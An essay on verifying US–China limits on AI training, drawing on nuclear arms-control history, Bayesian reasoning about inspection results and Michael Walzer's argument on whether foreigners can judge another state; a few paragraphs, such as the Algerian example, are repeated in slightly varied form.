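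Suspicion of Iraq was reasonable, because it had run a secret nuclear programme before 1991 while under inspection and had obstructed later inspectors for years. But many officials also explained away the lack of evidence by supposing that Iraq was very good at hiding things. If an official was 80 per cent sure that Iraq had hidden weapons, but thought a thorough search had only a 10 per cent chance of finding them, a search that found nothing would have lowered the official's confidence to 79 per cent, assuming a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If the official had given the search a 70 per cent chance, that confidence would have fallen to 56 per cent, and to 11 per cent after three independent searches that found nothing. Governments that asked for inspections ought to have decided beforehand how much a search that found nothing would count.

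### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Both cases make better monitoring look like the remedy. Daley argues that it can also leave two states with less room to agree.

The argument assumes a fairly modest treaty, under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and monitor them. If AI gets much better at analysing the monitoring data, the verifier will detect more violations, but it will also be able to extract more secrets from that data, including old data it has kept. Expecting this, the host shares less, which leaves the verifier less certain. Domestic opponents of the treaty then use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard, which requires still more access. Some of their demands will expose real defects, but Daley expects others to be "killer amendments" presented as engineering requirements.

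This builds on Coe and Vaynman's condition that the transparency needed to catch cheating must not exceed what the host can safely allow. Suppose, on an arbitrary scale, that a verifier needs 4 units of transparency and the host can allow 5, so a deal is possible. Better analysis might reduce the verifier's need to 3. But if it also made each item reveal more, so that the host could allow only 2, a deal would no longer be possible.

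Something similar happened with missile tests in the 1970s. Missiles radioed data to the ground during a test, and American satellites and ground stations intercepted it. Krass recounts that the Soviet Union began encrypting the data after its spies learned how good the satellites were. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 banned encryption that impeded verification, but didn't define what that covered. When the Americans complained, the Soviets reportedly asked which data they needed. The Americans didn't want to answer, because a full answer would have revealed how their monitoring worked and what it missed.

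Satellite photography, by contrast, became the basis of the arms treaties of the 1970s. Moscow at first called it illegal but dropped the objection in 1963, probably, in Krass's view, because it had realised that its own satellites would be just as useful. Satellites were hard to blind without an attack, and both sides benefited about equally from them. Data from inside a data centre are more like the missile data, since the host can withhold them and the more advanced laboratory has more to lose by sharing them. Daley's loop is therefore a serious risk for network taps and job records, but a smaller one for satellite images of buildings.

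Daley suggests slowing the loop by designing monitoring systems for *filterability*, meaning that the host could check what a device had collected, how long the verifier kept it and who had received it. Before negotiations harden, experts from both sides would also test the ways of cheating that critics describe, so that any demand for more access had to be based on measured results. A group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. Daley concedes that some leakage is unavoidable.

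### Worst cases and the one missed run

Panda and McKeon (2026) explain in *Trust, but P(verify)* that governments find it hardest to put aside worst-case scenarios when the stakes are highest. They note that the fear of a Soviet first strike never left American planning, and they expect the fear of an adversary crossing an AI threshold first to be just as persistent. They advise that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. The "missile gap" shows how such thinking can drive an arms buildup. In the late 1950s, many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own force. Satellite photographs then showed that the Soviets had only a handful.

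Engineers should still assume the worst when they design the equipment. Harack and colleagues assume that states can train models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms will improve fast, and that inspectors will have to deal with secret military work. Even so, they judge that states cannot yet verify rules on computation in data centres but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker reached a similar conclusion from the nuclear record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), on the condition that governments prepare early. Officials judging the evidence, however, have to ask how likely an evasion is, because someone can always imagine one that the checks would miss.

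Sceptics have long wanted a stricter test. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes with approval how the Reagan administration replaced the 1970s requirement of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification, which meant more on-site inspections. In *Verification After the New START Treaty*, Smith (2020) demanded rules that would "shut the door to rapid Treaty breakout", meaning a sudden build-up that leaves the other side no time to catch up. Breakout is a particular worry with AI because a state that has honestly slowed down still has its chips and could restart at full speed in a day.

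Sceptics can also argue that with AI, one missed training run might be decisive. During the Cold War each side had thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones hardly mattered. But a secret model that could design its own successors might put its owner permanently ahead. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* describes how a leading state might use AI to develop the missiles, surveillance satellites and missile defences it would need to threaten a rival's nuclear forces. If so, a 2.7 per cent chance of an undetected violation is a substantial risk. Daley accepts that a large lead might be decisive and durable, but adds that the leading state would then have little reason to join a monitoring scheme.

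The sceptics' argument is less persuasive when the alternative is a race with no limits. Suppose US officials think China would have a 10 per cent chance of winning such a race decisively. If China had a 5 per cent chance of cheating on a treaty, and cheating had a 50 per cent chance of being detected, the chance of an undetected violation would be 2.5 per cent. Even if every undetected violation were decisive, the treaty would be safer for the United States, as long as the United States could stop the violations it detected. An official who put the chance of cheating at 40 per cent would calculate a 20 per cent chance of an undetected violation, and would prefer to race. The calculation leaves out the danger that either country loses control of its own AI during the race, which worries many treaty supporters most.

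The chance of cheating also depends on the treaty. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks the aim should be to make cheating detectable and costly enough that complying is the rational choice. In a simple version, cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × penalty > chance of success × gain.

To deter cheating, the penalty must exceed the gain if the chance of detection is 50 per cent, but only one-ninth of the gain if the chance is 90 per cent. If the gain is lasting dominance over the other superpower, however, it is hard to name a sufficient penalty, and verification would have to work mainly by giving the other side time to respond.

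The time available depends on how the violator would use the model. Even with very capable AI, a state would probably need many months to build and launch a missile shield, and a rival would have a good chance of seeing the factories and rockets. Sam Winter-Levy argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that as long as nuclear deterrence holds, a lead in AI won't necessarily let one state dominate another. A cyberattack needs no factories, so a state that mainly feared a sudden attack on its networks might have only days between the end of a rival's secret training run and the damage. A verification standard adequate for the missile shield would be useless against such an attack.

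## Walzer's argument that foreigners cannot judge another state

The American philosopher Michael Walzer gave the best-known argument that outsiders lack standing to judge another state. He was writing about war, mainly about whether one country may invade another to free its people from a bad government. His argument is moral, separate from the legal rule against intervention, and builds on an essay by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill.

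### Mill's general rule

In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), Mill complained that hardly anyone had treated interference in other countries as a moral question. He wanted a test for when a country could intervene and when it was wrong to stand aside.

For Mill, the difficult question is whether a free country may send troops to help a people fighting its own rulers for liberty. If the rulers have no foreign army behind them, his answer is "as a general rule, No", because there can seldom be "anything approaching to assurance" that even a successful intervention would do the people good. He argues that free institutions last only if enough people will defend them against the generals and ministers who would prefer to rule without them. The only good evidence that people will do so is that they have already risked "labour and danger" to become free. If enough of them have done that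 to win, they don't need a foreign army; otherwise, Mill expects them to lose within a few years whatever freedom the foreigners gave them.

Mill considers the objection that people cannot learn the habits of free citizens under a tyrant, so someone else has to free them first. He admits that this would settle the question if foreign troops could really make a people free. But he thinks people are most likely to acquire those habits while struggling to free themselves, because they become attached to what they have fought for.

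Mill allowed exceptions to the rule against intervention. In 1849 a Russian army helped Austria crush a Hungarian revolution. Mill thought Britain would have been right to keep Russia out, since the Hungarians had shown they were likely to win, though it might have been wrong for Britain to join them against Austria alone. A country threatened by a coalition of despots may also ally itself with the despots' domestic opponents, and a country that has won a defensive war may refuse to make peace with a ruler who would be a permanent danger to it. In these two cases, Mill thought self-defence outweighed the reasons for staying out.

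Mill also excluded "barbarians", who he thought had no rights as a nation except the right to treatment that would prepare them to become one. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer rejects this exclusion and applies the test of self-help to all peoples.

In another respect, Walzer makes Mill's rule stricter. He reads Mill as believing that intervention necessarily fails to produce liberty, because a community is free only if its own members have won their freedom. But Mill wrote that helping foreign rebels can "seldom" be wise or right, and expressly declined to say never. If intervention only tends to fail, a foreigner with unusually good evidence might be justified in using it to produce liberty, but on Walzer's reading no amount of evidence could justify the attempt.

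### The presumption of fit

Four philosophers, Richard Wasserstrom, Gerald Doppelt, Charles Beitz and David Luban, objected that *Just and Unjust Wars* protected tyrannies. Walzer (1980), in *The Moral Standing of States*, answered them with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A state is a union of a people and its government. The people form a historic community, and its living members have a right to express their inherited culture through political forms they have worked out among themselves.
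2. Foreigners don't know enough of the community's history, and have no direct experience of the loyalties and resentments that hold it together. They can deny that the union is real, but only as speculation.
3. Foreigners must therefore presume, at least to begin with, that there is a "fit" between the community and its government. They must treat the state as a people living under its own traditions and not as a gang ruling for its own benefit.
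4. They must also presume that the citizens would resist an invasion, because people generally value their own community. This expected resistance is what rules out invading.

In Walzer's account, citizens owe their obligations to one another and the government is only their instrument, so no one is obliged to fight for a tyrant. If no citizens resisted, the invaders would be guilty of a lesser wrong than aggression, or perhaps of no wrong.

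Ignorance alone can't get Walzer from the second step to the third. It explains why foreigners need a presumption, but not why they should presume in the state's favour. Someone who knows nothing about a couple has no more reason to presume that they are happy than that they are miserable. Courts presume innocence because they think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, however many defendants turn out to be guilty. Walzer needs a similar reason to favour the state, and he gives one when he calls the presumption "simply the respect that foreigners owe" to a historic community.

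### Two kinds of legitimacy

Suppose a general rules by decree, jails newspaper editors and has never held an election. Whether this government is legitimate has one answer for citizens and another for foreigners, according to Walzer, because they have different decisions to make.

| | At home | In international society |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts on the answer | Citizens, who may obey or rebel | Foreigners, who may intervene or stay out |
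| The standard | Whether the government represents the community, by democratic values | Whether there is a fit of some sort, democratic or not |
| Governments that pass | One kind, or a narrow range | Many kinds |
| Weight of the citizens' own opinions | None | Considerable, along with their habits, religion and political culture |

The general's government fails at home, so the citizens have a right to rebel, whether or not they believe they have it. They are also free not to rebel. They may expect to lose, feel loyal to the general, or share what John Locke called people's "slowness and aversion" to give up their old constitutions. An invading army would take this choice away. Walzer therefore thinks a revolution can be justified when an intervention for the same purpose is not. Foreign officials must act as if the general's government were legitimate, by which he means they must not make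 war on it.

Wasserstrom and Doppelt objected that Walzer's argument was Thomas Hobbes's theory, in which any ruler who keeps control is legitimate. Walzer replied that "in a sense" they were right about international society, but that he did not intend to recommend Hobbes's theory to the ruler's subjects.

Beitz returned to the distinction almost thirty years later, in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited* (2009), and found it hard to state precisely. He points out that "fit" is first something foreigners must presume, then the standard that a government meets or fails at home, and then a fact that can hold even in an "objectively illegitimate" state. He suspects that there is only one kind of legitimacy here, and that foreigners are simply to presume that a government has it. If so, the general's protection abroad depends on foreigners' uncertainty about whether his government is legitimate,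 and it should weaken as their evidence improves. Walzer would need a separate standard for foreigners to avoid that result.

### When the presumption fails

Foreigners can set the presumption aside when the lack of fit is "radically apparent". Walzer allows three exceptions, which he calls rules of disregard:

- A state contains more than one political community, and one of them is fighting for independence on a large scale.
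- Another foreign power has already intervened in a civil war. Others may then help the opposing side, but only enough to restore the balance.
- A government is massacring or enslaving its own people. In 1980 Walzer added the expulsion of very large numbers.

The intervening state has to prove that its case is exceptional. The usual example of the third exception is India's invasion of East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, in 1971, after the Pakistani army murdered tens of thousands of people and drove millions over the border. Foreigners could know what the refugees were running from without understanding Bengali politics. Walzer says we can always assume that the victims, at least, condemn murder, slavery and mass expulsion.

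For Walzer, ordinary oppression doesn't justify invasion. Nardin explains in *From Right to Intervene to Duty to Protect* that if it did, political communities would lose the right to manage their own affairs. According to Nardin, Walzer sees "a chasm, with nastiness on one side and genocide on the other", rather than a continuum.

Real cases can be less clear, as Walzer's treatment of South Africa shows. Doppelt and Wasserstrom regarded apartheid as ordinary oppression, which would make it a counterexample to Walzer's rule. Walzer answered that black activists called themselves virtual slaves, and that if they were right, foreigners could treat virtual slavery like legal slavery. The South African government also classed black people as a separate nation, which made their struggle look like one for national liberation. Anyone applying these exceptions in 1980 would have had to know a good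 deal about South Africa and judge whether the activists' description was true.

Walzer has himself judged a foreign government. In *Just and Unjust Wars* he concluded that the South Vietnamese government had no real standing with its own people. It had received American money, weapons and advice for years and still couldn't defeat the insurgents without American troops. Walzer thinks any government in that position is clearly illegitimate. He is an American and reached this verdict mostly from public facts, so the ignorance his argument attributes to foreigners must be a matter of degree.

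Walzer argues that foreigners have the most difficulty judging another state during a civil war that no foreign power has joined. Most people hide if they can, or profess support for whoever controls their village, so foreigners have no reliable way to tell which side has a majority. Long-established tyrannies are almost as hard to judge. The Shah of Iran fell in 1979 to political currents that had been invisible shortly before.

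### What foreigners may still do

Walzer made this argument against military intervention, but in a footnote to the 1980 essay he extends it to "any external determination of domestic constitutional arrangements", whether or not the outsiders use force. He still leaves room for some diplomatic and economic pressure, and for other attempts by one government to influence another. He expects the line between such influence and external determination to be hard to draw, and he does not try to draw it because nearly all his critics were ready to use violence.

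Walzer also allows foreigners, even officials, to argue that a government is tyrannical and that its citizens have no duty to defend it. Mill likewise allowed a free country to give foreign rebels moral support by stating its opinion. But neither permits a country to go to war on the basis of such an opinion.

Walzer expects governments to judge how other states behave towards them. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, he argues that a state may strike first if its neighbour shows a clear intention to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. He thinks Israel met this test in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, expelled the UN force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Neither a neighbour's growing power nor its boastful speeches would meet the test. The Israeli cabinet had to read Egypt's intentions correctly,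 but did not have to know whether Egypt's government fitted the Egyptian people.

Walzer said more about measures short of war when he wrote about Iraq. In *No Strikes*, written for The New Republic before the 2003 invasion, he compared Iraq to a state "on parole" that had lost some of its sovereignty because of its earlier aggression. He considered this a just outcome of the 1991 war, with weapons inspections as its central feature. He opposed the invasion. He called disarming Iraq a legitimate goal but said the United States could almost certainly have achieved it by measures short of full-scale war.

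In a 2006 preface to *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer turned this into the beginnings of a theory of "force-short-of-war", which covers embargoes, no-fly zones and inspections backed by threats. In his view, a state may use such measures against a brutal regime that has committed aggression or massacre and seems likely to do so again. A lack of democracy would not be enough to justify them. The measures should spare civilians as far as possible, and Walzer thinks they work only if many states share the burden. He admits that embargoes and no-fly zones are legally acts of war, but finds them much easier to justify than an invasion because their consequences are more predictable.

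### The Algerian example

Walzer's most famous example is an imaginary case in which foreigners are not ignorant of the state they are judging. Revolutionaries come to power in Algeria promising a secular democracy with equal rights, but the result is a military dictatorship and religious republic that brutally represses its opponents and returns women to subordination under men. The regime has deep roots in the country's history and religion, and nobody doubts that it is Algerian. The Swedish government has a chemical that would turn everyone who drank it into a Swedish-style social democrat, with the knowledge and the will to build a state that respected rights. If the Swedes put it in Algeria's water, nobody would be hurt and no Algerian would feel any sense of loss.

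Walzer imagines that Sweden has a chemical that would turn all Algerians into Swedish social democrats if it were added to their water supply. He is "certain" that the Swedes should not use it, although he assumes that Swedish social democracy is far better than the Algerians' own system. He argues that the Algerians' religion and politics have value for the Algerians, and that foreigners' judgment of them can't override that value. He accepts the paradox that the Algerians have a right to a state that violates their rights, because it is the only kind they are likely to call their own.

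Walzer imagines that Sweden has a chemical that would turn Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats, and he argues that Sweden should not use it. In his example, the Swedes know that the Algerian regime fits its people, what the chemical would do and which society is better. If they must still stay out, the reason can't be that they know too little.

Nicaragua supports the same conclusion, though its government was losing popular support. The Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign against the Somoza dictatorship in September 1978 and won a second in the summer of 1979. Between the two, they regrouped and negotiated a much broader alliance, and their new partners made them commit to a certain kind of regime. Luban thought foreigners should have rescued the rebels in 1978. Walzer objected that a rescue would have cut the bargaining short, and that the foreigners and their favourite faction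 would have decided what kind of regime followed. Even a foreigner who could foresee Somoza's fall would have had the same reason to stay out.

In both cases Walzer bases his argument on self-determination, a people's right to settle its political arrangements through its own struggles. He makes this explicit when he asks who would do the calculating for a war to spread human rights. Rights, he says, distribute authority to make decisions. A doctor may know better than a patient whether an operation is worth the risk, but still needs the patient's consent to operate.

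Ignorance plays a smaller part. A foreign government can easily mistake a faction for a people, so anyone who invokes an exception should need strong evidence. But outsiders can overcome their ignorance. A Swedish historian who had lived in Algiers for forty years might understand the country better than most Algerians do, and Walzer would surely still not let her pour in the chemical.

Walzer's example can't show on its own that drugging the water is wrong because it damages the community. It would be just as wrong if Algerian democrats did it instead of foreigners, and much of the horror comes from changing people's minds without their knowledge. A better test would replace the chemical with twenty years of Swedish broadcasts and scholarships that persuaded most Algerians. Nothing in Walzer's footnote clearly rules that out. The Algerians would be weighing the arguments themselves and changing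 their politics through their own decisions, which is the process he wants to protect.

### The critics

Wasserstrom asked how an attack aimed narrowly at a tyrannical government could take any rights from people who had already lost them to that government. Walzer answered that they still have the right to decide whether and when to rebel, and that invaders override it. His answer is persuasive for citizens who are undecided about rebelling, but less so for those already in prison.

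Wasserstrom also thought that a modern state can control its citizens without their genuine consent. If he was right, foreigners can't infer much from a lack of revolt, which could reflect either loyalty or an effective secret police. Walzer pointed to the Sandinistas, who correctly believed that Somoza could not stay in power against active opposition. But one successful revolution is weak evidence about how much support other dictators have.

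Doppelt asked why a civil war should count as self-determination if the outcome reflects only the balance of military force within the country. Walzer denied that the balance is ever purely military. Soldiers and police officers come from families, villages and classes, and they won't fight long for a regime that has no social support. Foreign troops, by contrast, draw their strength from a different society. This is a good answer for a long war between large armies, but it is weaker where a ruler can pay a small, loyal force out of oil revenue.

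Luban proposed a different standard, that a war is just if it defends basic human rights to physical security and subsistence and does only proportionate harm. Walzer suspected that this would permit a great many wars. He also noted that the people concerned might not know they had the rights foreigners were fighting for. Beitz criticized the idea of a self-contained community, arguing that states had become so interdependent that none developed on its own. Walzer replied that local politics still mattered most, citing Yugoslavia, Cuba and Iran as countries that had changed course through their own decisions or revolutions.

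Outsiders can often recognise oppression, which is the simplest reply to the claim about their ignorance. Foreign reporters can interview exiles and count political prisoners, and they may know more than citizens whose newspapers the government censors. Walzer can concede nearly all of this, and he says himself that most states in history have been oppressive by democratic standards. But an outsider who knows how many people a government has jailed may still not know whether the rest of the population wants foreign soldiers to remove that government.

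The eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, whom Beitz mentions, thought that when an oppressed people asks a foreign state for help, the request itself shows that the unity of their own state has dissolved. Walzer draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that rebels who need a foreign army are admitting that they lack support at home, and that those with a clear majority behind them no longer need one. The same appeal could mean either, and a foreign government would need good local knowledge to tell which.

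Three of the four critics published rejoinders later in 1980. Doppelt called his *Statism without Foundations*, and Beitz wrote again about communal integrity. Luban, in *The Romance of the Nation State*, attacked the premise that people and government form a union. He called the nation-state a myth that glosses over class conflict, violence and repression. He blamed nationalism's indifference to human rights on the belief that the only right that counts in politics is the right to a unified nation-state.

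Walzer's Algerian example is open to a serious objection. He says that the regime expresses the Algerians' religion and politics, but half of them are women whom it has subordinated, and some of them presumably disagree. A foreigner who presumes that the regime fits its people is in practice deferring to whichever Algerians won the last struggle. Walzer answers that the losers may try again, and that outsiders can't take their place without ending the contest. He adds that people need a state of their own before they can enjoy any rights against it: "as individuals need a home, so rights require a location". But the need for some political community doesn't explain why people should have to put up with the one they have.

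### Later work on intervention and influence

Some later philosophers accept the value Walzer places on self-determination but question the rule he draws from it. In *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination*, McMahan (1996) assumes that sovereignty matters mainly because it expresses and protects the self-determination of peoples. He denies that respecting self-determination requires banning intervention in almost every case. On such a view, foreigners would have to ask in each case whose self-determination an intervention would harm and whose it would help.

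In 1979 Beitz presented Walzer's theory as an example of "the morality of states". He now thinks this obscured how far Walzer is from older writers such as Christian Wolff, an eighteenth-century German philosopher whose uncompromising view of sovereign rights ruled out humanitarian intervention altogether. Beitz identifies collective self-determination as Walzer's central value, which agrees with what the Algerian example suggests. That value also explains how Walzer can abandon a government that massacres its people, since such a government no longer protects anything he values.

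Walzer has since moved further in that direction in response to events. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, when no state sent an army to stop the killing, the debate moved from whether states have a right to intervene to whether they sometimes have a duty to. According to Nardin, Walzer came to think his original account, in which rescuers stop the killing and go home, was too simple. Where the causes lie deep in a society, rescuers may have to stay for a long time and help rebuild it. Nardin is untroubled by the resulting inconsistencies because he takes Walzer to be making political arguments, which aim to persuade, rather than philosophical proofs.

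Lucia Rafanelli has worked on the line that Walzer's footnote left undrawn. Rafanelli, in *Climate Activism Across Borders*, considers any deliberate attempt to promote justice in a foreign society, by a state or anyone else, and asks how much control it takes away from the people there:

| Degree of control | What happens to the recipients | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total | They can hardly act against the outsider's wishes, or can't form their own judgement | NATO's use of force in Libya in 2011; the Swedish chemical |
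| High | They can refuse only by sacrificing vital interests, or their judgement is impaired | Free-market conditions on IMF and World Bank loans in the 1980s |
| Slight | Refusing costs them something less than vital | Labour reforms that Oman adopted to get a trade deal with the United States in 2006 |
| None | The outsider only tries to convince them | Reports and films by an environmental group in New Delhi |

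Attempts also differ in whether outsiders overthrow the other society's political institutions, obstruct part of their work, bypass them or work through them. European banks bypassed American institutions when they withdrew money from the Dakota Access oil pipeline. A group of Indian citizens worked through American institutions when they sued a branch of the World Bank in the American courts over pollution from a power plant.

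The scale shows why economic pressure is too broad a category to allow or forbid as a whole. Oman wanted the trade deal because its oil was running out, but it could have refused the labour terms and managed without the deal. If Omanis had been starving, the same terms would have left them no reasonable choice. Rafanelli thinks leaving people so little choice is morally suspect even if the results are good.

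Walzer is warier of pressure than his footnote might suggest. Rafanelli reports that in a 1997 book Walzer counted even sanctions, cultural boycotts and public condemnation as intolerance towards another state, though he thought such intolerance was sometimes justified. Rafanelli takes toleration to mean presuming that people are entitled to live by their own values and choices, and argues that some foreign influence is compatible with that. Such influence can be permissible even against ordinary injustice, where Walzer's objection to intervention is strongest. Rafanelli would presume in favour of methods that exert little control, and of people who have had little power in world politics.

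None of these categories depends on how well the outsider understands the other society. A foreign campaigner who only tries to persuade may be badly informed, but the people who live there can say so and ignore the advice, whereas they can't ignore an army. Rafanelli's defence applies only to outsiders who are trying to make the other society more just, so a state that put pressure on another for its own safety would need a different defence.

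## Whether that argument rules out verifying AI development

Walzer wrote about armies and constitutions, and nobody seems to have applied his argument to the verification of AI. The objection below is therefore a reconstruction, not anyone's published view. A government that wanted to keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres could put it like this:

1. Foreigners are in no position to judge another political community.
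2. To verify a state's AI development, they have to make such judgements.
3. They should therefore not try to verify it.

The objection is hardest to answer when it concerns a verifier's conclusions, since photographing a building doesn't involve judging anyone. If a laboratory in Hangzhou broke a compute cap, the US government would want to know whether the Chinese government had ordered the run, whether the Chinese regulator had known about it, and what the Chinese government planned to do with the model. The answers depend on how power works inside China, which Walzer thinks is the sort of thing foreigners don't understand. He adds that foreigners' conduct towards another state can't, at least at first, be "determined by either knowledge or judgment". But a finding of non-compliance is a judgement, and governments would act on it. The Chinese government would face the same problem if the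 laboratory were in San Francisco.

### Russia's complaint about nuclear inspectors

Russia has come closest to making this objection in arms control. In 2012 it attacked the IAEA's plans to expand its practice of tailoring inspections to each country as a whole. *Russia's Safeguards Problem* (Hibbs 2012) reports that Russia and a few other states feared the results would be subjective. Russia also complained of double standards. The IAEA had treated Iran harshly for unreported nuclear work, but in 2005 it did not find South Korea non-compliant, even though that country had failed to report enriching uranium with a laser. Russia also questioned whether information from third parties would bias the system (Carnegie Endowment 2014).

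The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) lists the only six factors about a state that inspectors may consider, and rules out "political or other extraneous considerations". One factor is how well the state cooperates, which includes whether it files reports on time, gives inspectors visas and answers their questions.

That answers only part of the complaint. Cooley and Moran, in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, considered scoring the factors and decided that nobody could meaningfully quantify them as a whole. An inspector can count a state's late reports, but the count won't show whether they were late because officials lacked money, skill or authority, or because the state didn't want to cooperate.

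Russia was still complaining in 2026. *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, a Russian delegate's speech to that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, calls for inspections that respect sovereignty and the presumption of innocence. But the speech also describes IAEA verification as a reliable tool, so Russia is asking inspectors to judge fairly rather than to stop judging.

### Fit and compliance

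The presumption of innocence is also different from Walzer's presumption of fit. If 90 per cent of Americans would approve of their government secretly breaking a compute cap, a government that did so would fit its people very well but would still have broken its promise to China. A hated dictator might keep every promise. Presuming fit therefore gives foreigners no reason to presume compliance, and they can find a breach without saying anything about who ought to govern.

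Walzer (2006), in *Arguing About War*, recalls that the coalition of 1991 put constraints on Iraq's future behaviour but treated its constitution as irrelevant to its decisions about war and peace. In The New York Review of Books, he also defended the inspections that followed as part of the right way to avoid a war, so he evidently didn't think his argument ruled them out.

In practice, governments mix the questions. Walzer also remarks that nobody considered going to war over France's weapons of mass destruction, and that Iraq was dangerous because of the character of its regime. A government may therefore choose which countries it wants to inspect based on its view of their politics. A treaty with equal duties removes most of that choice, because American sites would be open to inspection on the same terms as Chinese ones.

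AI could harm people abroad, which makes it hard to maintain that a country's technology, like its religion, belongs to its common life and is no concern of foreigners. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which held that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people elsewhere from activities that began on its territory, and argues that this principle covers threats to life from AI. The court has no authority over China or the United States, and a duty to prevent harm doesn't give a neighbour the right to inspect. But the principle does weaken the claim that a dangerous training run is a purely domestic matter.

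Walzer himself describes the world as a community of nations, with minimal rights that protect their integrity and regulate "their commercial and military transactions". A mutual limit on AI training would fit that description fairly well.

### Findings that need political judgement

How much a verifier has to know about the host's politics depends on the question:

| Question | Chinese example | American example | Political judgement needed? |
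|---|---|---|---|
| Are the declared chips there? | Ascend serial numbers at Horinger | Nvidia serial numbers at Abilene | No |
| Does a computation match its log? | Answers from a Qwen model, run again | An hour of training at OpenAI, run again | No |
| Does the electricity match the declared jobs? | Meters in Hohhot | Meters in Wisconsin | No |
| Is an official body independent? | The Cyberspace Administration | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Yes |
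| Does a company act for the state? | Huawei | Anthropic | Yes |
| Can staff speak freely? | An engineer at a firm with a Communist Party committee | An engineer whose visa depends on the employer | Yes |
| What does the government intend? | What it would do with a hidden model | What it would do with a large lead | Yes |

An inspector can check whether 10,000 listed chips are present without having a view on either country's political system. If ten are missing, finding out what happened to them takes some knowledge of how data centres repair and scrap equipment, which engineers in both countries have.

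These technical findings can be enough to show a breach if the negotiators word the commitment well. If both states promise that no organisation on their territory will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, any such run breaks the promise, whoever ordered it. If they promise only that their governments won't sponsor such a run, the verifier also has to trace the order for it through a foreign bureaucracy.

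An outsider could easily misread official bodies such as CAISI, the part of the US Commerce Department that tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with the laboratories. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* recounts that in April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations while the administration put a new executive order into effect. A Chinese analyst could conclude that CAISI says whatever the White House wants, or could see a factional quarrel that has little to do with whether CAISI tests models honestly.

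The Cyberspace Administration is both a state agency and a Party office, so it would seemingly never expose a secret state project. But its place in the Party may give it more power over a company than an independent regulator would have.

Nuclear inspectors don't have to judge whether a national authority is independent. Cooley and Moran write that, because such an authority is usually part of the government, inspectors have to assume it "to be complicit" in any diversion by the state. Inspectors apply this rule to every national authority, so they accuse none in particular. An AI treaty with the same rule would not accept a certificate from CAISI or the Cyberspace Administration as proof that the agency's own government had complied. The drawback is that inspectors repeat some work that an honest national body has already done. The IAEA still hasn't worked out how to save effort by relying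 on national inspection records without weakening its own checks.

Verifiers can make a similar assumption about companies. Scher and Thiergart envision states being involved in future AI projects, and they want verification methods that could withstand an adversary with a state's resources. By that standard, verification equipment has to be equally secure whether Huawei is acting for the Chinese government or for its shareholders.

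The verifying government has to face the question when it decides how to respond. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors, and the central government eventually sent in its own inspection teams. A hidden cluster of chips might likewise belong to a province that was deceiving Beijing. If so, a private warning would probably work better than sanctions. The Asia Society describes a 2026 US export order that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. The order makes Anthropic look like a national asset, but the same government had just removed an official for having worked there.

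Inspectors also need local knowledge to interpret an interview. An engineer working in the United States on an H-1B visa who loses their job generally has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. A Chinese interviewer might not consider that this could be why the engineer avoids a question. Inspectors can most safely use an interview to decide where to look. If the engineer mentions a computing job that ran in March, they can check that month's records, which can support a finding even if nobody knows why the engineer mentioned it.

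Intentions are harder to verify, because no record can prove them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could show other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to violate their sovereignty. One proposal is to write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how a developer wants its models to behave. Inspectors could confirm that the text was there, but they couldn't easily check whether training had made the model follow it. Nor could Beijing learn from any inspection whether the next president would keep the commitment.

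A treaty can limit conduct and leave intentions alone, but a view of the other government comes back in the officials' prior. For the earlier pair, who began at 1 per cent and 30 per cent, each alarm from checks with 90 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms multiplies the odds of cheating by 18. If further alarms come from independent methods, the officials' estimates become:

| | One alarm | Two alarms | Three alarms |
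|---|---|---|---|
| Official who began at 1% | 15% | 77% | 98% |
| Official who began at 30% | 89% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

After three independent alarms, the two officials nearly agree, even though neither has learned anything about the other country's politics. Prior beliefs matter much more where the checks are weak, as they are for undeclared sites. The second step of the objection has some force there, since two Americans who disagree about whether Beijing is hiding a cluster may differ mainly in how they view Beijing.

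### Consent

Walzer holds that rights determine who may decide, so even a doctor who knows best needs the patient's permission. A treaty gives inspectors the same kind of permission. If China agrees to let American inspectors into Horinger, it has exercised its right to decide for itself, and the inspections don't violate that right. The presumption of fit also supports the agreement, because foreigners who must treat a government as its people's own have no ground for rejecting its signature on a treaty.

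This extends Walzer's argument a little, because he was explaining why foreigners may not invade rather than who may sign treaties. But the sovereignty he presumes would mean little if a government couldn't make binding agreements.

Consent also has to last. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that governments are likely to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and will probably prefer agreements they can leave. It warns that a state left with too little sovereignty under an agreement is more likely to violate it. New START let either side leave on three months' notice. If a compute treaty had the same clause, a state that gave notice and began a 90-day training run as soon as it was free to would finish about six months after giving notice. Its rival would have that long to respond, provided inspections continued during the notice period.

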